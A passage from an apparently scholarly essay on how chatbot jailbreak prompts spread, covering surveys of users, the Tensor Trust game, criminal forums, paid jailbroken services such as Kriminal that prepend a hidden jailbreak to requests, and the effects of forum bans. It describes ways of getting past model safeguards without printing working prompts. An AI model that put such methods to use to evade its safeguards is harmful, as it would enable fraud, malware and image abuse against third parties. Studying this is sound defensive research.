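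The experts' imitation is surprising if we expect newcomers to copy prompts and experienced people to adapt them. The experts may have imitated more because they had more prompts to draw on. But imitating "to some degree" could mean anything from pasting a prompt to borrowing its premise, so they may also have been adapting prompts.

### A survey of ordinary users

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, studied jailbreaking among people who were not selected for their interest in it. In June and July 2024 they screened 3,270 British adults through Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. The group closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. About a third used a chatbot at least once a week, and they analysed answers from 906 of these weekly users.

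The researchers did not use the word "jailbreak" in their questions, because people may jailbreak a chatbot without calling it that. They asked whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused a request. Those who said yes were asked whether they had ever tried to make it produce something it had at first refused, and if so, why.

| Answer | People | Share of the 906 |
|---|---|---|
| Had noticed a refusal | 351 | 38.7% |
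| Had tried to get past one | 231 | 25.5% |
| Reason: exploring capabilities or limits | 129 | 14.2% |
| Reason: entertainment | 121 | 13.4% |
| Reason: getting specific information | 120 | 13.2% |

People could give more than one reason, and 103 did. Of the 231 who had tried jailbreaking, 114 had done so once and 117 several times. Grosse and Ebert also report a jailbreaking rate of 28%, apparently because they left out 72 people with no recorded answer to the question about refusals.

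The definition is very broad. It counts both successful and failed attempts, and it includes people who only rephrased a question. One respondent had wanted help with a gory scene in a book, and another said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Few security researchers would call either of them an attacker, and Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may often be a better description. The figure is best read as the share of regular users who had ever kept trying after a refusal. They made up about two-thirds of those who remembered being refused.

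The definition is too narrow in one respect. Someone who pasted in a jailbreak at the start of a conversation might never have seen a refusal, and would then have skipped the question. Deshmukh and colleagues found that story writers who used jailbreaks usually began with them, so the survey may have missed some of the people who relied most on copied prompts. It also didn't ask where people got their wording, so we can't tell how many of those who tried to get past a refusal, perhaps a quarter of weekly users, used a prompt from a forum.

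About 32% of the men had tried jailbreaking, compared with 16% of the women. People who rated themselves as more skilled with chatbots were also more likely to have tried it. But neither gender nor skill was a significant predictor when Grosse and Ebert put all the characteristics into one statistical model. Some respondents may have forgotten a refusal or preferred not to mention an attempt, even in an anonymous survey.

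Fun and curiosity were common motives in both the survey and the interviews. Over half of the survey's jailbreakers wanted information, but that motive hardly came up in the interviews. This is probably because Inie and colleagues recruited people who enjoyed discussing jailbreaks in public, and someone who only wants an answer has little reason to join the discussion.

Both studies also include little about people who want sexual or romantic role-play. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examines Reddit posts about Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters. Users complained far more often about too little sexual content than about too much, and some asked for ways around the company's filters. Several of the most reused jailbreaks in the chat logs that Zhao and colleagues collected have openly erotic names, which suggests that this group matters a great deal.

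### How far jailbreakers resemble hackers

Sociologists and anthropologists studied people who defeat computer restrictions long before chatbots existed. Their work suggests what to look for among jailbreakers, but hackers are not a single culture. In *Introduction*, a post to an academic mailing list, the anthropologist Gabriella Coleman compares encryption advocates, free software developers and the underground that breaks into computers, and argues that they have different moral outlooks. A trait found in one of these groups may not apply to jailbreakers, even if people call both "hackers".

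**Reputation.** Steven Levy's 1984 book *Hackers* described programmers who judged one another by skill and ignored degrees and job titles. Jailbreakers clearly show off their results and enjoy the response. SessionGloomy compared the popularity of DAN posts, and on Reddit a Character.AI user's success drew the reply "Wow that is amazing, how did you get it past the filter?" But the claim that a good reputation gets someone's later prompts copied more rests only on analogy. None of these studies measured that effect, and Mazambani and colleagues' results from ordinary forums suggested the opposite.

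**Free sharing.** Levy's hackers believed that information should be free. Holt (2005), in a dissertation on computer hackers, found that they tended to hack alone but shared information through loose social networks. Many jailbreakers likewise work alone and post what they find. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) reports that users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, treat its restrictions as puzzles and exchange ways past them, though they also criticise one another for crossing moral lines. There is good evidence that jailbreakers share, but less that they do so on principle. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed talked more about fun, credit and public safety, and some sellers charge for access to jailbroken models.

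**Apprenticeship.** Holt also found that hackers taught newcomers the group's norms through their networks. Jailbreakers ask for advice and learn from examples, but they can copy a post without ever speaking to its author. Most accounts in Shen and colleagues' archive posted a single jailbreak, which doesn't suggest long training. Some of the group chats in the interviews may have worked like apprenticeships, but for most users the comparison is speculative.

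Culture Digitally's *Hackers*, an essay on the history of the word, describes the hacker underground as small, close crews that practise secrecy. The sociologists Tim Jordan and Paul Taylor pointed out in 1998 that hackers must hide what they do from the authorities but need an audience to win recognition. Jailbreakers face a milder version of this conflict, because when they post a jailbreak they mostly risk having it patched, not being prosecuted. Some asked others on Discord to keep prompts off public sites, but the people Inie and colleagues interviewed published freely, and several wanted developers to notice.

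Hackers scorn people who only use others' tools, calling them "script kiddies". The interviews with jailbreakers contain no equivalent. Participants were careful about credit, and one insisted that most of the examples in a widely read blog post were other people's work. This shows respect for authors, but it isn't evidence of scorn for copiers. Jailbreakers may well look down on people who paste prompts they don't understand, but none of these studies recorded it, and the interviews included few people likely to have experienced it.

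Like hacking, jailbreaking attracts more men than women. Inie and colleagues suggest that this may be because men more often enjoy tinkering with technology. The survey found no significant difference between men's and women's motives, which makes that explanation less certain.

### How motives affect which prompts people copy

People don't always know why they chose one prompt over another, and those who agree to an interview may remember the more flattering reasons. Researchers can check these accounts against records of what people copied.

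*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies Tensor Trust, an online game in which players guard an imaginary bank account by writing instructions for a language model. Other players try to break in by submitting text that makes the model reply "access granted". Each player can read every attack on their own account and see whether it worked. The attacks are mostly prompt injections rather than jailbreaks, but players can copy them just as easily.

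The researchers had records of 415,644 attacks on other players between June 2023 and February 2024. For each attack a player received, they found similar ones that were circulating at the same time but had not reached that player. Within a week, players reused 10% of the attacks that had beaten them, compared with 0.03% of the similar attacks they had not received. They evidently copied attacks that had succeeded, and mostly ignored near-misses, in which the model began with the right words but added more, which the game counted as a failure.

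This is strong evidence of direct bias towards attacks that work. Players who were already attacking others did most of the copying, so seeing a working attack did little to turn newcomers into attackers. In 23.2% of the successful break-ins that Chen and colleagues analysed, players used texts they had previously received. In the rest, players must have written the texts themselves or found them somewhere the records don't cover.

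Tensor Trust is unusually well suited to this kind of selection because it rewards success and reports every result. Forum readers often see only a screenshot of one good answer, with no record of the failed attempts, so they may copy a prompt that doesn't work reliably. Those who came for entertainment may not care much about that.

People with different motives should favour different prompts. Someone who wants information should pick whatever works and drop it once it is patched. Someone who wants a laugh should care more about novelty, and may get bored with a prompt that still works. Explorers might lose interest in a restriction once they have beaten it. Role-players are likely to stay with a prompt that produces good stories, and may put up with some refusals. These are inferences from what people say they want, because no study has yet asked jailbreakers about their motives and then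 tracked which prompts they copied.

The person who posts a prompt and the person who copies it can also want different things. Someone who wants attention may add a threat or a funny character to a famous jailbreak, even if the addition does nothing to defeat the safeguard. A reader who only wants an answer may then copy that version because it works, which spreads the addition too. A jailbreak could therefore become more theatrical over successive versions even if everyone who used it cared only about whether it worked.

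## Jailbreaks on criminal forums

People share jailbreak prompts for free on criminal forums, as they do elsewhere, but some also sell access to chatbots they have already jailbroken. Selling access changes how jailbreaks spread and makes them harder to study.

Much of what the public hears about this trade comes from companies that sell protection against it. According to Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*, a screen recording promoting the criminal chatbot Xanthorox was an advertising stunt, and alarmist security blogs added to the product's mystique. Two academic studies from 2026 looked instead at what forum users wrote to one another.

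### Two studies of forum posts

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) uses CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. The researchers searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. Many of these threads probably had little to do with AI, since "model" and "prompt" are ordinary words.

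For close reading, they took 300 threads at random, spread across forums and dates, and another 300 spread across topics that a computer program had identified. They also used a language model to find 2,603 more that seemed to concern "vibe coding", having AI write software from plain-language instructions. Two researchers sorted all these threads into themes, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

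The language model's selection looked the most relevant, but Hughes and colleagues warn that it would have been "wholly misleading" on its own. It missed some uses of AI that were far more common in the other samples. The researchers later added posts up to 10 July 2026 and read 575 threads to see what had changed.

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, studied fewer threads and chose them more narrowly. An AI search tool from Flare Systems, the security company where Paquette works, returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025 on malicious uses of AI. The researchers read summaries of these and kept 163, containing 2,264 messages from 21 forums. They left out threads about making pornographic images, which may have removed some discussion of jailbreaks.

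Forum posts are an incomplete record of what criminals know. Dupont and colleagues point out that skilled criminals may keep their most valuable methods to themselves, and that some posters are probably undercover analysts. Someone who posts a jailbreak openly may no longer need it.

### What forum users say about jailbreaks

Jailbreaking made up 12.8% of the themes that Dupont and colleagues recorded, compared with 16.4% for specific criminal AI products. Most jailbreak threads explained general principles or supplied a complete prompt. Users also compared models, describing DeepSeek as compliant and Claude as resistant. When one user offered to pay for a Claude jailbreak, another replied that one would be difficult to get because Claude's developers had recently offered $15,000 to $20,000 for one.

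Some posts linked to academic papers about new jailbreaks. Creo and colleagues had warned that ordinary users could copy techniques from published research, and these posts show that at least a few people on criminal forums look there for jailbreaks. It is unclear whether anyone got a published jailbreak to work.

Working jailbreaks became harder to find. Hughes and colleagues describe early successes, then widespread frustration from late 2024, with most methods lasting only a few days or a week. The large prompt families of 2023 lasted for months, but people may have kept posting related prompts after individual ones stopped working.

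Some users turned to open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. An old jailbreak keeps working on a downloaded copy, so a single prompt could more easily displace all the others among these users, although neither study tracked individual prompts to see whether this happened.

Jailbreaking was still a major concern on the forums in the first half of 2026, and the methods had become more elaborate. One method switched between two companies' models partway through an answer. Hughes and colleagues take this as a sign that the companies' safeguards were fairly successful. Creo and colleagues found almost no growth in complexity in older chat logs, but they measured only the wording of messages and would have missed a method whose complexity lay in the software around the prompt.

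### Whether jailbroken models teach beginners to hack

Hughes and colleagues think security companies often overstate how much AI without safeguards helps unskilled people commit computer crime. They found no significant evidence that beginners had learnt to hack from "Dark AI", meaning chatbots that sellers advertise as built or jailbroken for crime. There was a great deal of interest in these products, but most of the posts asked for free access or speculated about the future. Users who had tried them often said that they were not very useful, or that the code needed an expert to fix it.

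One explanation is that beginners can already get ready-made tools. Forum members sell or give away scripts and rent out whole attack services, so few beginners who want to attack a website need a chatbot to explain how to write the software.

Hughes and colleagues also argue that newcomers want company and a sense of belonging as much as knowledge, which fits older accounts of hackers learning through social networks. In their view, talking about Dark AI is itself a way of taking part. Members enjoy getting a chatbot to discuss forbidden subjects and showing the results to one another, whether or not the answers would help anyone commit a crime.

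The evidence for the first explanation is stronger than for the second. A forum is a poor place to look for people who taught themselves with a chatbot and never joined a forum. Members said they came for human contact, but the paper's examples are complaints about AI-written posts, which are weak evidence of how people learn. Some users also blamed Google's AI summaries for falling forum traffic, so a few would-be newcomers may have gone to AI for answers instead.

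The researchers reply that if AI had made a large difference, guides and tools based on it should have appeared for sale. That argument is reasonable for a method that thousands of people use, but it doesn't rule out success among a few who kept quiet. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that some of these communities may have moved to Discord, Telegram or YouTube.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud on the dark web forum Dread, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. It sorted discussions by stage of the fraud. Only eight of more than 1,000 AI-related events concerned carrying out the fraud or extracting the money. Most AI discussion was about the tools and abilities fraudsters need beforehand. The study only partly supports the idea that AI lowers the barriers to crime.

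Experienced programmers got more out of AI, mostly by asking for ordinary coding help. Criminals need plenty of software that isn't criminal in itself, such as a script that sorts emails, and they can get it without a jailbreak. From January 2026, many forum users adopted Claude for this kind of work, while beginners complained about the results. Experienced members sometimes mocked people who posted AI-made hacking tools, although users disagreed about whether relying on AI showed a lack of skill.

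### How selling changes what people copy

The earliest large study of paid services is *Malla*, by Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024). They collected 13,353 listings from nine criminal markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023, and identified 14 commercial services built on language models. Hughes and colleagues give the study's total as 212 services built on eight underlying models. The larger number apparently includes publicly available projects, which Lin and colleagues treated as a separate category. That would average more than 26 services per model, so counting services greatly exaggerates how many different models criminals had.

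A seller can keep a jailbreak prompt on a server instead of posting it on a forum or a free prompt-sharing site. The server adds the prompt to each customer's request before sending both to the model, so the customer types only the payload. If customers like the result, they recommend the service, and the prompt gains users without anyone copying its text.

Prompts should vary less when only the seller can edit them. Selection also acts on whole services, because that is what customers choose between, so a seller with an excellent prompt may fail because of a high price or an unconvincing advert. Public posts record the names of services and what people say about them, but not the wording of the prompts.

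A criminal AI service's name is a poor guide to what it contains. Dupont and colleagues counted 27 such products in 50 threads. Many had similar names, such as FraudGPT, DarkGPT and EvilGPT, and 21 were mentioned only once or twice. WormGPT, the most frequently mentioned, first appeared in 2023, and other sellers have since reused its name. Researchers quoted by The Record found that new versions in 2025 were adaptations of existing models, while CyberScoop describes a WormGPT 4 whose underlying model is unknown. Tracing the products' lineage by name would therefore connect some that may share no text.

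Buyers cannot inspect the prompt. Some forum users suspected that criminal AI tools were scams or police traps, or could steal their data. Dupont and colleagues suggest that the police could exploit this distrust by discrediting sellers or flooding the forums with fake products.

Patches may also slow the spread of free prompts more than they slow paid services, although nobody appears to have measured the difference. When a free prompt stops working, each user has to notice the failure and find a replacement. The seller of a paid service can replace the prompt once for all customers, perhaps before most of them notice, and has a financial reason to keep checking that it works.

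Selling creates a weakness too, because every customer loses access at once if the model's developer closes the seller's account. The developer can also read the hidden prompt, since the seller has to send it to the model. Identical text in thousands of requests from one account should be easier to spot than the same text from thousands of separate users, unless the seller keeps rewording it or spreads the requests over many accounts.

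Secret prompts may also come from public sources. In 2024, people who said they had developed a widely reported criminal chatbot told a forum that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Hughes and colleagues quote them as saying that anyone could do as well with a well-known jailbreak. Sellers can therefore take prompts from a forum without sharing any of their own.

### Kriminal and Luciferus

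In 2026, security companies described two services that use different methods to supply answers that mainstream chatbots refuse to give. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* examines Kriminal, which has an ordinary public website and costs between $12.99 and $99 a month. Its sellers advertise that it is not a jailbreak wrapped around another company's model, but the code that the website sends to visitors' browsers lists the service's suppliers, with xAI's Grok as the main model.

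The researchers also asked Kriminal for its instructions, and it revealed a jailbreak prompt that they say is sent with every request. Someone who obtained the prompt this way could post it on a forum, so keeping it on a server doesn't guarantee secrecy. When asked which model it was, the chatbot answered Grok 4, but the code refers to versions of Grok 3. ThreatDown rightly treats such answers as only suggestive, and the code is much better evidence.

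ThreatDown argues that Kriminal is hard to shut down because it relies on many legitimate companies, each of which sees only part of the operation. This is true of companies such as its payment processor, but xAI receives both the jailbreak and the customers' questions. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) notes that Grok's terms forbid jailbreaking and reselling, and that neither company had said publicly whether it had acted against the accounts involved. Kriminal could also switch suppliers, since its code already lists other models.

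ThreatDown, the business arm of the security company Malwarebytes, calls Kriminal one of the most popular tools in the criminal market. It does so in an article that advertises a longer report with the warning "You have six months to prepare." But according to Kriminal's own website, the tool has just over 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. Sellers have reason to exaggerate these figures, so actual use may be even lower.

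Luciferus is a subscription service that a seller advertised on the Exploit forum in August 2026 as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The seller claims that the service runs on their own 120-billion-parameter model, according to *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026). The security company Sophos could not verify this and suspects, with low confidence, that the service uses Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. The advert lists prices of $35 to $75 a month, while the service's website lists about $22 to $47.

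Sophos asked Luciferus for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely, and Luciferus supplied source code. The researchers didn't run the code, so the test shows that the service will answer such a request but not that the code works. In its report, *Devil's advocate?*, Sophos presents the lack of safeguards as lowering the technical barrier to cybercrime. Sophos sells security products, and a single untested program is weak evidence for that claim.

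| | Free jailbreak prompt | Kriminal | Luciferus, if it uses an open model without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users pass on | The text | The service's name | The service's name |
| Who can edit the prompt | Anyone | The seller | No jailbreak needed |
| Who responds to a patch | Each user | The seller | Nobody, because a patch does not reach the seller's copy |
| What the developer can do | Patch the model or filter | Patch, or close the seller's account | Very little after releasing the model |

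Markovic explains that a service like Luciferus should last longer than a jailbreak of ChatGPT or Claude because it never had safeguards that a patch could restore. That advantage depends on which model the service uses. Sophos says that many services claiming to have their own model probably use an altered open model, custom instructions or other software built around existing models. If Luciferus were sending jailbroken requests to a commercial model, it would have the same weakness as Kriminal.

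### Whether unrestricted models are replacing jailbreaks

Criminals who can use a model that never refuses may no longer need jailbreak prompts. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, ThreatDown counted 6,644 models that their publishers had labelled "uncensored", "unfiltered" or "abliterated" (altered to remove refusals). SiliconANGLE reports that people downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days.

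Those downloads don't show that replacement is happening, because one person or automated program can download a model many times, and people also want unrestricted models for lawful purposes such as erotic fiction. The option also isn't new, since Lin and colleagues found a service in 2023, FreedomGPT, that used an uncensored open model.

The main argument against open models replacing jailbroken commercial ones is quality. Forum users in 2025 liked the privacy and looser restrictions of open models, but several complained that models running on home computers were much slower and less capable than commercial ones. Hughes and colleagues report the same drawbacks. These complaints may soon be outdated, because a paid service can remove the need for expensive hardware, as Luciferus may do, and better open models could narrow the gap in ability.

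Sellers were still using jailbreaks in 2026. Kriminal is one example, and *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another, a Russian-speaking seller who built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. A service can also combine jailbreak text with open models. SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models* reports that Nytheon AI, a criminal service that uses open models, came with about 1,000 tokens of instructions to ignore content policies. So not every service based on an open model is a replacement for jailbreaks.

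For now, jailbreaking mainstream models and using unrestricted ones appear to coexist. Hughes and colleagues found that talk of Dark AI had declined since early 2024, largely giving way to talk of jailbreaking mainstream models. If unrestricted models were replacing jailbreaks, talk of them would probably have grown instead, although some users who gave up on jailbreaking mainstream models did move to open models. The decline could also mean that people satisfied with an unrestricted model had stopped discussing it.

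Records of use would be better evidence than forum posts. Ahmed (2026) reports in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* that the security company SOCRadar found AI chats on exposed servers linked to ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and demand payment. Researchers could sort such messages by model and check whether a jailbreak came first. A shift over several years from jailbroken commercial models to unrestricted ones for the same kinds of request would be strong evidence of replacement. Researchers would need to put requests that required neither a jailbreak nor an unrestricted model in a separate category, because a criminal who gets ordinary coding help from Claude hasn't replaced a jailbreak.

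Hughes and colleagues suggest measuring how well safeguards work by tracking what people charge for making prohibited images. The same could be done for jailbreaks, though a falling price could mean either that buyers had moved to unrestricted models or that new jailbreaks had become easier to find. Researchers could distinguish these by watching what buyers do after a patch. If they return as soon as a new jailbreak appears, they still prefer the commercial model. If they stay away even when one is available, they have probably found an alternative.

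## Forum bans and a withheld jailbreak

Most people who share jailbreaks for free depend on platforms that other companies own. In December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum with more than 229,000 users. In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, one of the best-known jailbreakers, announced a new universal jailbreak but declined to publish it. Withholding a prompt keeps it from spreading in the first place, whereas a ban removes prompts that people have already had the chance to save.

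### The end of r/ChatGPTJailbreak

Reddit banned the forum without warning, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb, which reported the ban within hours. On the page that replaced the forum, Reddit said only that the community had broken Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of the site. Some users speculated that their prompts had interfered with Reddit's data-sharing deals with companies such as OpenAI.

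Image abuse is a more likely reason. That month, WIRED magazine reported that people were using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photos of clothed women into "bikini deepfakes". *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) summarises the report. In a Reddit thread about Gemini, Google's chatbot, users exchanged prompts for making such images. One user posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked for a version in a bikini, which another user supplied. Reddit removed the request and the image after WIRED flagged them, and a spokesperson said that Reddit had banned the forum that hosted the thread. Mwende doesn't name the forum, but r/ChatGPTJailbreak fits the description and the date.

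Even so, Reddit's motive is uncertain. The spokesperson referred to its rule against intimate images made without consent, but the notice cited Rule 8. Reddit may have preferred a broad rule because it had several complaints about the forum. It is also unclear whether WIRED's enquiry prompted the ban, because the ban may have come first.

In its own limited tests, WIRED found that requests in basic English could produce these images. Some of the abuse therefore needed no jailbreak, so closing a jailbreak forum would not prevent it.

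PiunikaWeb reported that Discord servers were filling up with people from the banned forum and that others were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, but it gave no numbers. Open Measures, a company that monitors online threats, found jailbreakers mainly on Discord, Telegram and the anonymous message board 4chan, according to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*. That would fit a move away from Reddit, but jailbreakers were using Discord long before the ban, so their presence there doesn't show how many came from r/ChatGPTJailbreak.

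### X's new terms and a Telegram group

At about the same time, Pliny noticed that X, formerly Twitter, was changing its terms of service. From 15 January 2026 the terms forbade jailbreaking, "prompt engineering" and prompt injection intended to override safety controls, and X could close the accounts of users who broke them. The terms also let X use users' prompts to train Grok, the chatbot built into the site, so a jailbreak tried on Grok could help X's developers block it.

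Reddit's ban, X's terms and the removal of some projects from GitHub looked coordinated to PiunikaWeb, but their similar timing is weak evidence of that, especially since each company had its own reasons to act. X was about to face a scandal over Grok. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the detection company Copyleaks estimated that, on 31 December, about one nonconsensual sexualised image of a real person appeared every minute in the stream of images it was watching.

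X can close accounts on its own site, but it can't control where people discuss Grok. The Pixel Envy blog post *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* discusses an article by Emanuel Maiberg of the news site 404 Media, who had followed one Telegram community for a couple of years. The group's members look for ways past the safeguards of AI products in general, not just Grok, and use what they find mostly to harass and abuse women. Based on the methods they exchanged, Maiberg expected Grok's problem to get a lot worse before it got better.

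The group has lasted through many model updates, which suggests that it doesn't depend on any one prompt. It may depend more on finding a model with weak safeguards. Maiberg calls this abuse the "cost of doing business" with image generators but adds that some companies prevent it better than others. Pixel Envy objects to the phrase because it makes the harm sound unavoidable, even though companies choose how much freedom to give users.

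### Studies of earlier Reddit bans

Nobody appears to have measured the effect of the r/ChatGPTJailbreak ban. Measuring it is difficult because it requires knowing what members would have done if Reddit had left the forum open. Researchers who studied earlier bans, mostly of hate forums, estimated this from similar people or forums that a ban had not affected.

In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) studied two forums that Reddit banned in 2015. One was r/fatpeoplehate, where more than 150,000 subscribers mocked overweight people, and the other was a smaller forum for racist abuse. The researchers paired each person who had posted at least five times in either forum with someone who used similar forums and had an account of similar age, activity and popularity.

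After the ban, 21.2% of the r/fatpeoplehate group stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10.5% of their matches. The difference was smaller for the racist forum, at 19.3% and 15.7%, but more of its members deleted their accounts (21.3%, compared with 13.4%). Those who stayed on Reddit posted about as much as before.

But they used far fewer hateful words. Chandrasekharan and colleagues listed words typical of each forum, picked out the hateful ones by hand, and compared how often members and their matches used those. The gap between the two groups shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for the racist forum, or by 82% and 59% with the longer, unchecked lists. The researchers found no significant rise in hate speech caused by the ban in the forums that members moved to.

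Part of this fall is almost automatic, because the figures cover posts anywhere on Reddit and the members had lost the place where they posted most of their abuse. The fall is still informative because they didn't resume the abuse elsewhere on the site. Some tried to by setting up replacement forums at once, but Reddit banned these or they died out within a few weeks.

The study couldn't follow people who left Reddit. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation*, followed two communities that set up their own websites. One was r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, which moved when Reddit stopped most members from posting in February 2020. The other was r/Incels, a forum for men who blamed women for their lack of relationships, which Reddit banned in November 2017. The researchers collected posts and comments for 120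 days before and after each move. The totals for posts and comments combined are below.

| Community | Users before | Users after | Posts before | Posts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald | 80,002 | 38,510 | 2,954,705 | 2,670,797 |
| r/Incels | 18,088 | 2,270 | 358,053 | 410,903 |

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that both communities lost users, newcomers and posts when they moved. The loss of users is clear, but the new incel site had 15% more posts in total than the old forum, written by an eighth as many people. Both findings can be right, because the researchers looked for a sudden change on the date of the move, and posting can drop sharply that day and recover over the following months.

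The people who moved had already been unusually active on Reddit. The researchers matched some of them across sites by username and found that they posted less after the move. The new sites had more posts per person because casual members had stayed behind. On the Trump site, users became more hostile and toxic. Most changes on the incel site were too small to be sure of.

The incel figures leave out users who moved elsewhere on Reddit. After the ban, many incels gathered in a new subreddit, r/Braincels, which lasted until autumn 2019. Gothard, Dewhurst and colleagues (2021), in *The incel lexicon*, collected about 3.6 million comments from r/Incels, r/Braincels and a later replacement. They counted 36,301 people in r/Incels over its lifetime and 56,698 in r/Braincels. Some of the users who seem to have vanished in the table had therefore probably moved to these newer forums.

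In 2015, by contrast, the replacements did not last long. Reddit quickly banned several of them, but it left r/Braincels open for nearly two years. A ban may therefore achieve little unless the platform also removes the forum's successors.

Gothard and colleagues mainly studied vocabulary. They compared the incel comments with two million random Reddit comments and picked out 22 words that incels used far more than other people, many of them insulting names for women, then tracked how often these appeared. Of 16 words or groups of related words, ten stayed steady by the usual statistical standard and four more by a looser one. Each ban reduced the number of comments, but the people who regrouped kept talking in much the same way.

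A ban can also lead some people to leave a movement. Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements*, studied r/exredpill, a Reddit forum for people who want to give up the beliefs common on forums like r/Incels. They used 48 other forums with similar audiences to predict how active r/exredpill would have been without the bans. Activity was 88% higher than predicted after Reddit banned r/Braincels, and 65% higher after it banned r/MGTOW, a forum for men who reject relationships with women. Quarantines, which hide a forum from searches and show visitors a warning, had no reliable effect.

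The percentages sound large because r/exredpill was small. The researchers estimate that the bans brought it 46 extra people from r/Braincels, whose archive contains about 50,000 users, and 21 from r/MGTOW, whose archive contains about 120,000. They note that these are minimums, since some people read without posting or return under a new name.

In *When the Echo Chamber Shatters*, Trujillo, Rosenblatt and colleagues call the evidence on forum bans partial and mixed. That seems right, though the findings differ partly because teams measured different things. Bans reliably shrank the audience but had much less effect on the most committed members.

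### Which results should apply to jailbreak prompts

Jailbreak communities should also attract fewer newcomers after a ban, because people can stumble on a public Reddit forum but rarely on an invitation-only Discord server. A ban is therefore most likely to cut off casual users, like the many who tried DAN only a few times.

A ban should have less effect on the supply of new prompts. A few persistent accounts posted a disproportionate share of the jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' archive. If jailbreakers behave like the members of r/The_Donald and r/Incels, these committed users are the most likely to regroup elsewhere. Regrouping may be harder for them than for the Trump supporters, whose moderators had a backup website ready months in advance, but jailbreakers already had Discord servers to go to.

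The fall in hate speech after forum bans is a poor guide to what banning a jailbreak forum would do. Someone who posts abuse usually wants an audience, so closing the forum removes much of the reason to post. Using a jailbreak requires only a chatbot, so members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak could stop posting altogether and keep using the same prompts in private, where no study of Reddit would detect it.

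The persistence of incel vocabulary should apply even more strongly to prompts. Slang survives a ban only if enough people go on using it, but one person with a saved copy can repost a whole prompt exactly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the forum's 229,000 users had a one in 10,000 chance of having saved a particular prompt, independently of the others. The chance that nobody saved it would be

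(1 − 0.0001)^229,000

or about one in nine billion. For an obscure prompt that each user had only a one in 100,000 chance of saving, the figure would be about 10%. A ban could therefore destroy some little-known prompts, but almost certainly not the popular ones.

Comments are harder to save than the prompts themselves. When Reddit bans a forum, its posts and replies become inaccessible, including those reporting whether a prompt still worked. These reports go out of date with every patch, so old copies are of little use. Without one another's results, users have less information for choosing between prompts, so a ban may bring the spread of prompts closer to random drift. Researchers have not tested this.

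A ban also hurts defenders. Developers can use publicly reported jailbreaks to train their filters, but closing a public forum moves more sharing to places that developers and researchers find hard to see. Some Discord users were already asking others in 2023 to keep prompts off public sites.

The recovery forum has no obvious equivalent for jailbreaking, because most people who jailbreak a chatbot for fun or for an answer don't belong to a movement they might want to leave.

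A single ban isn't enough to answer these questions. If a prompt became less common in early 2026, the cause could have been the loss of the forum, a patch, a new model or a change in fashion. Researchers would learn more by pairing prompts posted only on r/ChatGPTJailbreak with similar ones that were also on Discord, and checking chat logs for both before and after the ban. Patches would affect both kinds, so a larger fall among the Reddit-only prompts would suggest that the ban was the cause. But with data from only one forum, researchers couldn't tell whether the next ban would have the same effect.

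### Pliny's jailbreak and the "model bans"

On 24 July 2026, Pliny announced a universal jailbreak said to work on all the leading models. Pliny withheld the text, citing fear of "more model bans". Without the prompt, outsiders can't check how often it works, on which requests, or how detailed the answers are. They also can't tell whether it would meet Anthropic's strict definition of a universal jailbreak.

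Pliny was most likely referring to events of the previous month. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 soon after its release. The US Commerce Department responded with export controls, and the model went offline worldwide for a time, according to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses, prompt industry response*. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, describes this as an order to withdraw both Fable and a related model, Mythos, because officials feared people could coax them into revealing security flaws in software. Anthropic later restored Fable with an updated filter, which it says blocks that jailbreak in more than 99% of cases.

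Security specialists disputed whether there had been a jailbreak at all. The programmer Simon Willison collected some of their objections on his blog. One critic he quotes argues that the prompts worked because they were ordinary defensive requests, the kind people make to find a bug, fix it and test the repair (Willison, 2026). The critic adds that a developer couldn't remove that ability without making the model worse at defensive work. Willison feared that officials now looked ready to ban any model that could help people secure their code.

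If a dispute over requests to fix bugs could make a model unavailable to all its users, Pliny had some reason to worry about a prompt that got every leading model to accept every kind of request. But a universal jailbreak doesn't always lead to a ban. Earlier in 2026, testers at a British government institute found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within hours. CybersecAsia reports that OpenAI responded by adding more detection systems and layered defences to the next version, GPT-5.6.

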